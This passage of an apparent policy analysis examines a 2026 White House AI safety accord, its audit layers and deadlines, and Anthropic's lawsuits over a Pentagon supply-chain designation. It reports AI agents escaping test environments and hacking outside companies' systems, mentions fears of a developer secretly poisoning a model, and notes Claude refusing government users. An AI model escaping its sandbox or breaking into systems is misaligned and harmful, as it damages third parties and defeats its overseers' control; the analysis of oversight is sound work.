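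Trump could have signed a voluntary version without a statute, but doing so would have been less worthwhile, since the body could not have compelled a reluctant company to join and officials could seek voluntary promises without creating an institution. Trump had not reviewed the plan when Bloomberg described it in July, and it is unclear whether he ever saw the August draft.

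## The September 2026 accord between the president and six companies

On 29 September 2026, a month after reports that work on the regulator had stalled, Trump and six companies signed a one-page document on AI safety. It creates no regulator and no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

Pressure on the president to act had grown over the summer. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked into other companies' systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) counted four cases in which Anthropic's models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered outside systems without permission. Meta had also disclosed a testing incident. Opposition to data centers was another problem for Republicans five weeks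 before the midterm elections, according to *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

"Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any human. *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, explained that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence therefore concerns models that companies already train and sell.

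### The four layers

Trump posted the accord on Truth Social, his social network, with the signatures on a second page. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which SpaceX had bought. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for OpenAI on the day Sam Altman gave the keynote at its developer conference.

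The companies agreed to what they called "four layers of controls and audits". The fullest account of the wording is in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI.

| Layer | Task | Who receives the results |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment; cover cyber, biological and chemical threats; keep models from hacking into systems | The board committee |
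| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | The board committee |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | The board committee |
| Independent committee of the board | Oversee the other three layers and ensure that the company fixes what they find | Nobody outside the company |

News outlets differed on how strongly the document calls for the four layers. ANI used the word "mandate", Reuters wrote that the document "urged" them, and Mascellino wrote that companies "should" establish them. The weaker verbs suit a document that sets no penalty for companies that do nothing. But the signatories also wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which is a promise that nobody can enforce yet.

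They added that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." This commits nobody to support a law, but it would be a little awkward for any of the six to argue later that such audits are unworkable. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices as models improve.

The accord's first layer reaches further than the June order. It applies from training onward and includes biological and chemical risks, while the order deals with cyber abilities and lets the government look at a model only shortly before trusted partners receive it. The earlier start matters because the summer's incidents happened during testing, when a model can do harm before a pre-release review has begun.

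### What the signatories left out

The signatories set no penalties or timetable, as Stan (2026) noted in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*. They also gave the government no role in checking the results, and they didn't promise to publish any audit, although they wrote that the four layers would give the public confidence.

Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer from earlier, had signed. Its auditor finds that the company's monitoring misses one in three attempts by a model to reach the open internet. The auditor tells the board committee, which is supposed to make sure that staff repair the fault. The repair would delay a launch, so the directors postpone it for three months. Larkspur has broken its commitment, but the accord gives no official the power to intervene and requires no one to tell the government or Larkspur's customers about the finding.

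The accord's design resembles the way listed companies check their accounts. After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires listed companies to assess their own financial controls and to have an audit committee of independent directors. Larger companies must also have an outside auditor examine the controls. The accord includes similar roles for internal controls, an auditor and a committee, but it has none of the safeguards that support them in financial reporting. Financial auditors work to public accounting standards, and a separate board, created by the Act, inspects their work. Companies publish the results of their assessments and audits, and executives who knowingly certify false reports can go to prison.

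An AI auditor also has less guidance than an accountant. There is no agreed way to establish that a model behaves as intended, so an auditor hired and paid by the developer will have wide discretion over what counts as a pass. Critics of an industry-funded regulator had compared this conflict of interest to credit ratings before 2008. The board committee may also be weak, at least at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors who are supposed to oversee his company.

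### The executive order of the same day

The executive order that Trump signed on 29 September only changed the term that federal agencies use for AI, and it imposes nothing on AI companies. Trump also called on Congress to put the new term into law, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The law firm Arnold & Porter noted in November that the order leaves the legal definition of AI unchanged.

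The order helps explain why the stronger plans failed. Trump could have used it to tell agencies to collect the companies' audit reports or to ask federal contractors for the four layers. He had the legal power to do either but did neither, and conviction better explains that choice. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

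Trump gave a more practical reason, telling reporters that it was very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are so complex. That is hard to reconcile with the accord's reliance on outside auditors. But he also said he was considering a board of ten people to police the safety of AI tools.

### How Zuckerberg drafted the accord

If press accounts are right, the idea for the accord came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson. They sat next to each other at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before the lunch. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang about principles the executives could bring to their next meeting with Trump. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang helped gather support among the guests.

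Semafor published this account on 30 September, citing one source and two others who confirmed it. Politico reported the same day that five people familiar with the meeting described Zuckerberg as the chief architect. Two of the five said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Stan, who relays both reports, adds that Meta declined to comment to Politico.

The evidence of Zuckerberg's role is much stronger for the September accord than for the cancelled signing in May. In September two newsrooms reported the same sequence of events, and Meta didn't dispute it. The newsrooms may have shared some sources, but Zuckerberg, who reportedly warned Trump against government vetting in May, almost certainly wrote most of the safety policy that Trump signed four months later.

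Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD attended the lunch, but none of the three companies signed. The reports give no reason. Microsoft had agreed in May to let the Commerce Department test its models and had supported the plan for an industry-funded body in July, so a general dislike of oversight is unlikely to be its reason. Amazon and Microsoft run much of the computing infrastructure that other companies' models run on, and they could keep doing so without adopting any of the four layers.

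The accord was signed about a week after the dinner, whereas officials had worked on the industry regulator for months without producing an order. Company influence can explain the difference, since the companies wrote terms they could accept. So can limited legal power, because a president who depends on consent moves fastest when the companies bring him a text they have already agreed on. Internal division may also have played a part. The accord gave no agency a role, so the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the intelligence agencies had nothing in it to fight over.

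Zuckerberg's accord can't have caused the draft order for a regulator to stall, because the draft had apparently stalled by 28 August and the conversation with Johnson came in late September. The accord may have made officials less eager to revive the draft.

### Is it a start?

Zuckerberg defended the accord, telling reporters that "this is a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to" and that nobody meant it to be the only thing the companies would ever do. Amodei also called it only "a start" and said that ways of dealing with AI's "very real risks" were still under discussion. His signature is notable because he was the most prominent advocate of slowing down work on frontier models, and because the Pentagon had designated his company a supply-chain risk. David Sacks was more satisfied, writing on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to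 Trump's leadership.

There is a reasonable case for beginning with an accord. A company that is alone in paying for audits and holding back faulty models loses time to its rivals. If six competitors adopt the same controls together, each loses less by being careful, and they can start without waiting for Congress.

Critics reply that the companies can't hold each other to the accord. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race among developers would reduce the harm, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord does little about that race. A signatory that skips an audit to launch first faces no penalty, and its competitors may not notice if the results stay private.

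The critics got an example the same day, when the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed security warnings from their own staff months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. If the report is accurate, OpenAI employees were already doing part of what the second layer calls for, and they failed because managers didn't act. Under the accord, such warnings would also go to independent directors. That would help if the directors were willing to overrule management, and they would be more willing if someone outside the company could later ask what they had done.

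### The deadlines of 3 December

The four promises had no deadlines for 65 days. On 3 December the six companies agreed to deadlines after meeting a task force that the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force. Semafor reported the deadlines first, and the White House posted them on X that evening. Stan (2026) lists five deadlines in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*.

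| What each company owes | Due |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
| An announced plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent directors, as a goal only | 31 January 2027 |

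Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He led the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term, so he knows the system of audits and board committees that the accord resembles. His vice chairs are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management, and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in January 2025. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also attended the meeting.

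The dates give some support to Zuckerberg's claim that the accord was a start. Hiring an auditor by the end of the month is a concrete step, and a reporter can ask each company on 1 January whether it has done so. The companies also gave the dates to a government body, which can at least embarrass any company that misses one.

But the commitments remain voluntary, and the deadlines mostly cover preparations. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies are due to produce only a plan for the technical controls by 31 December, and each can choose its own timeline. The January standards are internal. The companies promised only to "aim" for a meeting of the board committee, so a company whose committee hasn't met by 31 January could still claim to have kept its word.

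### How companies kept their 2023 promises

Seven AI companies had already made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. According to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), the companies promised to test their models internally and externally before release, guard against hackers and disloyal insiders, label AI-generated content, and share information about risks.

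Five of the six companies behind the accord had therefore already promised outside testing. The exception was xAI, which Musk launched in the same month as the first commitments. The internal team and the board committee are new. But the accord requires less openness than the 2023 commitments, whose signatories also agreed to report publicly on what their models could do and where they fell short.

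In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments of 2023 into a detailed scoring rubric and graded all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed about its conduct. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%.

The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the 16 companies averaged 17%. Eleven of them scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. This promise is among the more important ones because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards.

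The rubric gives credit only for disclosed conduct, so these scores don't show that companies broke half their promises. Some of the companies with a zero may guard their weights well, since a company has good reasons not to describe its defenses to potential thieves. A company can also score too high by publishing an impressive policy that its staff ignore. The study found that two years after the signing, outsiders often could not tell whether a company had done what it promised. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be verifiable and that companies disclose, without waiting to be asked, how they meet them.

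By that standard, the accord is mixed. An outside auditor can examine security arrangements that a company can't safely publish, which is better than a promise nobody checks. But if the audits stay private, researchers who try to grade the accord in 2028 will have less evidence than Wang and colleagues had.

Deadlines make it easier to tell when a company has broken a promise. In 2025 xAI set itself a May deadline for finishing a promised safety framework, and TechCrunch reported within days that the company had missed it. If xAI had promised the framework only "in due course", no one could have shown that it was late.

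The earlier commitments were also part of a plan to regulate. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented them as steps to take while the government moved "urgently on regulatory action". Seven weeks later, Biden signed the order that required developers to report on their most powerful models. Trump announced no such follow-up in September 2026.

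### How a promise can become enforceable

Even a voluntary promise can have legal consequences, most directly under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bars deceptive business practices. The FTC can act against a company that makes a misleading claim that matters to buyers. In 2012 Meta, then called Facebook, settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises. It paid no fine but accepted an order on its future conduct, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

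How easily a signatory could be sued for deception depends largely on how specific its claims are. A court would struggle to decide whether a company's controls are "robust" but could establish whether it has hired an independent auditor, so the December commitments made the signatories easier to sue than the September text did. However, deception law punishes misleading claims and doesn't oblige companies to go on keeping a promise, so a company could avoid liability under that law for its later conduct by announcing that it was leaving the accord.

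The FTC would also have to choose to bring the case. When asked how the government would deal with misuse of the models, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball points out, not the FTC. The president can now dismiss the FTC's commissioners at will, so the agency is unlikely to act against a company that signed a document with him unless he has fallen out with that company. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws and don't answer to the president.

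Shareholders can also sue over false statements that affect a company's share price. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, they can sue directors who knowingly ignore serious warnings. Boeing's directors settled such a case for $237.5 million in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 Max. The fourth layer therefore has more force than it appears to, because directors can't plead ignorance once an auditor has reported a fault to the board committee. The risk of such suits may also tempt a company to ask its auditor for mild reports.

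People harmed by a model could also cite the accord in a negligence case, where courts consider what careful companies in the same industry do. Six chief executives or presidents have now signed a description of those practices. OpenAI already faces a class action over a break-in by its models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Duball, that suit relies on California's computer fraud law. The plaintiffs didn't need the accord to sue.

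The government could act through procurement without waiting for a lawsuit. If an agency wrote the four layers into its contracts, a supplier that failed to carry them out would be in breach and could lose the work. A supplier that knowingly certified a false audit to get paid could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. The president could start this with an executive order, but it would not bind a developer that doesn't want federal business.

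Only a statute would bind every developer, including those that did not sign the accord. Trump still opposed federal AI legislation when he signed it. Speaker Johnson, whose dinner conversation with Zuckerberg had led to the accord, told reporters that the technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI and that consensus was "elusive".

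## How the government treated companies in and out of favour

Four days before Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the accord, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude the company's AI model, Claude, from its supply chain. A month earlier, a trial judge in California had ruled that the government illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it.

Anthropic's two lawsuits are the best evidence on whether political alignment affects how the government treats an AI company. Most accounts of the stalled orders come from anonymous officials, but in the lawsuits the government had to produce memos and emails and defend its reasons to judges. The lawsuits concern only one company, however, so determining whether loyalty made the difference requires comparing Anthropic's treatment with that of other companies.

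### The contract dispute

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The fullest account of what followed is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks a target without a human decision. Anthropic could not enforce these terms technically because it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude.

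In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous attacks and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI changed what surveillance could do.

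On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI. Private negotiations stayed polite, but Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on how democracies use AI, and news reports quoted Hegseth dismissing models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it. It is hard to see how both threats could be sincere, since the first implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

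### The ban and the designations

Trump responded on Truth Social the next afternoon, calling Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordering every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies like the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this rule would have stopped a cloud provider with a single military contract from selling Anthropic computing power.

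The Pentagon produced its justification afterward, in a four-page memo dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had been negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when the company began acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. No US company had publicly received such a label before, according to The Decoder's *US appeals court refuses to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*. On 4 March Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest contract draft.

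Civilian agencies had already begun to comply. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's post, and the Treasury announced on 2 March that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes, in separate letters signed the same day, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Disputes under the two statutes go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. Lin heard one, and the other went straight to the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit).

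| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense law of 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Reach | The Pentagon's national security systems | Information technology across federal agencies |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
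| Court | Lin's trial court, then the Ninth Circuit | The D.C. Circuit |
| Latest ruling | Lin struck down the designation on 27 August | The court upheld the exclusion, 2–1, on 25 September |

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's orders and the § 3252 designation. She wrote that if the Pentagon worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reported. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop. Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

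The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. In its order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. It did not decide whether the designation was lawful. The judges saw no evidence that the dispute had made Anthropic speak less, and noted signs that the publicity had brought it customers. But they accepted that the company's legal challenge was substantial, and sped up the case.

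Under the two orders, civilian agencies could use Anthropic's Claude again, but the Pentagon could keep it out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, an article in the conservative magazine National Review, called the label "plain old bullying" and stressed that the April order did not endorse Hegseth's decision.

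At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges sounded sympathetic to the Pentagon. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quoted Judge Gregory Katsas's concern that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a black box. The third, Judge Karen Henderson, harshly criticised Hegseth's decision.

### Lin's finding of retaliation

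To prove retaliation under the test that Lin applied, a company must show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not just that it could have.

Lin ruled on 27 August that Anthropic had met this test and the government had not. Much of her evidence came from the officials themselves. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo listed its dealings with the press among the reasons for distrusting it. The punishment also went far beyond the contract. The federal regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac stopped using Claude too, although it had no military operations that Anthropic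 could disrupt.

The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the new term without criticizing it publicly. Lin was unconvinced, partly because the Pentagon had worked with the same two limits for two years and never recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. This is the weaker part of her reasoning, because Hegseth changed the contract policy in January, and officials may have tolerated the limits in 2025 but found them unacceptable in 2026. The timing of the punishment also doesn't show whether the government was responding to the refusal or the criticism, because Amodei refused the term and criticized it in the same statement, one day before Trump's post.

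The change in the government's account is harder to explain away. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not reach or alter a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Michael dropped the claim a week later, and government lawyers argued instead that the company might secretly "poison" a future version. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, so only the government's distrust of the company set Anthropic apart.

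Lin also found that the Pentagon had broken the rules for making a designation. Section 3252 requires the secretary to consider milder measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but Hegseth's letters to Congress contained no such explanation. Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the undersecretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still bargaining with Anthropic. The government's lawyers also admitted that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on all business with the company.

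Anthropic lost on one broad claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using its products. The ruling bars agencies from carrying out this ban because it was retaliatory and imposed without due process, but it leaves open whether a president could order a similar ban for a legitimate reason. The Pentagon can still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

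### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that elected leaders and the law decide what the military may do, and that a supplier with its own list of forbidden uses takes over part of that decision. A company that sells the Pentagon a fighter jet has no say over its missions. This argument doesn't depend on anything Anthropic said in public. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argued that commanders face real uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses.

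Two episodes made that worry more concrete. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An exception that needs a phone call may come too late in combat. The second episode followed the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on a small news site, relays press reports from the court record that Anthropic had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about the use of its technology.

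The majority of the D.C. Circuit accepted this argument on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas, joined by Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Claude had refused government users more than once. The dispute over the January operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority saw a risk even though Anthropic has no kill switch, because the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude and Anthropic shapes each one in training.

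The evidence for these risks is weaker than the opinion suggests. The refusals the government relied on in Lin's court occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to how it used Claude in the operation. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before approving it, which reduces the risk of a hidden flaw, although they cannot test every situation that might arise in a war.

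The Pentagon's better argument is that ending its own contract with Anthropic would not remove Claude from products that other companies build for the military. Lin replied that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memo and that ordinary procurement rules seemed able to handle it. The D.C. Circuit thought Hegseth was entitled to make "a clean break" without examining every contractor's use of Claude.

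### Why the judges disagreed

The rulings differ largely because § 3252 refers to "an adversary" and § 4713 to "any person". Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer, sells the Pentagon a model and openly trains it to refuse to identify protesters from photographs. On Lin's reading of § 3252, the Pentagon can stop buying the model but can't call Larkspur a supply-chain risk, because Larkspur is not an adversary and is hiding nothing. On the D.C. Circuit's reading of § 4713, the Pentagon can call Larkspur a supply-chain risk, because Larkspur has manipulated the product to deny a function, whatever its intentions. The majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute, § 3252.

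The courts disagreed about free speech, and the wording of the statutes can't explain why. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Lin was reviewing a wider set of actions, including the president's ban across the government and Hegseth's order to contractors. A customer can easily have reasons other than retaliation for dropping a supplier that refuses an essential term, but a ban at agencies that have nothing to do with war is much harder to explain that way. So the government could have had a lawful reason to drop Claude and still have punished Anthropic unlawfully.

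But this only partly reconciles the rulings. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, and both rest largely on Michael's memo. Lin found that the designation was retaliatory, as were the wider bans, and the courts can hardly both be right about Hegseth's motive.

The judges also did not divide strictly by party. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and Joe Biden appointed Lin. Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the statute covers deceptive and subversive acts. Bot Mutiny quotes her warning that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

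In the D.C. Circuit case, fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic, including one from former military leaders and one from employees of OpenAI and Google. Thayer filed the only one for the government. Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who questioned the June export controls, wrote one of the fifteen, so he is not a neutral observer of how the administration treats Anthropic. Who wrote the briefs matters more than how many there were, because rivals' employees had little commercial reason to help Anthropic keep its contracts.

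### Where the cases stand

Lin's ruling is the latest decision on the § 3252 designation and the government-wide ban. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, Axios expected the government to appeal. The government had already appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, where both sides agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit.

The Pentagon's exclusion under § 4713 is still in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case record kept by legal researchers, still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive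 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, but Henderson's dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling make a rehearing more plausible.

If the September ruling survives, the head of any federal agency could tell an AI supplier to accept a term or be excluded as a security risk, because the statute covers all agencies. This would give the government strong leverage over companies that want federal business, although Congress never set a standard for AI models. The trade group CCIA, whose members include the Anthropic investors Amazon and Google, argued in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling adds to contractors' uncertainty.

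### Cooperation during the lawsuits

Officials kept working with Anthropic while they fought it in court. In April the company briefed several agencies on Mythos and gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei discussed "opportunities for collaboration" at the White House. The Northern District of California cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency began deploying the model around the same time. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and the defense secretary called Anthropic a threat.

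Lin took this as evidence that officials never believed in the threat. A more charitable explanation is that an agency may want a model for finding software flaws but not want the same supplier's product in weapons systems, where a refusal could lead to deaths. That would justify the narrow exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld, but not Trump's order that every agency stop using all of Anthropic's technology.

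Anthropic's relationship with the government improved unevenly. In June the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. In September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of a thaw, but the Pentagon kept defending its label on the company. Amodei had lunch with Trump and signed the accord on 29 September, and two weeks later his lawyers petitioned the D.C. Circuit. By December, Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic, was a vice chair of the task force that set the accord's deadlines.

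The government treated the company inconsistently, which fits internal division better than a president simply rewarding friends and punishing enemies. The Pentagon, Commerce and the White House each seem to have had their own policy toward the company. But division explains the later exceptions better than it explains the original ban, because Trump ordered the ban himself and agencies across the government obeyed it within days.

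### OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia

OpenAI is the closest comparison. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, it announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Sam Altman said the agreement reflected OpenAI's own opposition to domestic mass surveillance and its insistence on human responsibility for the use of force. If the Pentagon accepted the same limits from OpenAI that it rejected from Anthropic, that would be strong evidence of favoritism, especially since OpenAI's president was a major donor to a pro-Trump group.

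However, OpenAI's published contract language allowed all lawful purposes and tied most of its limits to existing law and Pentagon policy. The Pentagon therefore kept the final say over how the technology was used, which it would not have had under Anthropic's terms. OpenAI soon announced an extra clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, so the two companies' terms differed less than the government's treatment of them.

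In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and said the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump. But if the safeguards were only for show, OpenAI had conceded what Anthropic would not, and the Pentagon had a reason other than loyalty to prefer OpenAI. That could explain why OpenAI won the contract, though not why Anthropic faced a ban at every other agency.

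The government's treatment of xAI can be compared before and after the company's owner, Elon Musk, fell out with President Trump in June 2025. Trump threatened on Truth Social to end the federal contracts of Musk's companies. On 14 July, days after xAI's chatbot, Grok, had praised Hitler, the Pentagon announced an AI agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same ceiling it gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In August, WIRED reported that the White House had told the government's purchasing agency to restore Grok to its list of approved products "ASAP". Musk and Trump did not appear together in public again until September.

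xAI did not lose its government business over Musk's open quarrel with the president. The usefulness of Musk's companies may have protected them. That July, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had reviewed the contracts of SpaceX, then a separate company, and judged most of them vital to the Pentagon and NASA. Musk may also have expected a reconciliation, and by the time of the award the two men had stopped attacking each other daily. Unlike the president's threat against Anthropic on Truth Social, his threat against Musk did not automatically become policy.

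Nvidia had good access to Trump throughout, but the government still restricted its chip sales to China. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the government now required a license to sell its H20 chip there, and that it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion as a result. In July, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licenses. Officials then asked for 15% of the revenue. Nvidia reported in August that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment.

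The chip did not change between April and July, so something else must explain the reversal. Huang's access may explain it, but the administration was also negotiating with China over rare earths, the metals that many electronics need, and officials linked the chip sales to those talks. AMD, Nvidia's smaller rival, received similar terms for its own chip. Even if Huang won the concession, the government extended it to a competitor and charged both companies for it.

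| Episode | Standing with Trump | What the company had done | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, April 2025 | Good | Sold a chip designed to meet earlier export rules | License requirement for China |
| xAI, July 2025 | Poor, after Musk's break | Released a chatbot that had just praised Hitler | Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | Distant | Kept its two limits | Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million |
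| Nvidia, August 2025 | Good | Sold the same chip | Licenses, for 15% of revenue |
| Anthropic, February–March 2026 | Openly hostile | Refused the new contract term and criticized it in public | Government-wide ban and two designations |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Good | Accepted "all lawful purposes" | Classified contract |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | In litigation, but cooperating on Mythos | Released two advanced models | Export controls |
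| OpenAI, June 2026 | Good | Prepared an advanced model | Request to limit the launch |

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had to hold back powerful models within two weeks of each other, which suggests that officials were responding to what the models could do. But Anthropic received a legal order that forced it to withdraw products already on sale, while OpenAI received a request before launch. Officials may have been harsher on Anthropic because they were fighting it in court, or they may have learned from the disruption that the first order caused.

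### Loyalty, usefulness or conduct

Loyalty alone is a poor predictor of how the government treated these companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon offered the same contract ceiling to a company whose owner had just broken with Trump and to one that had never supported him. Friendly companies also faced restrictions.

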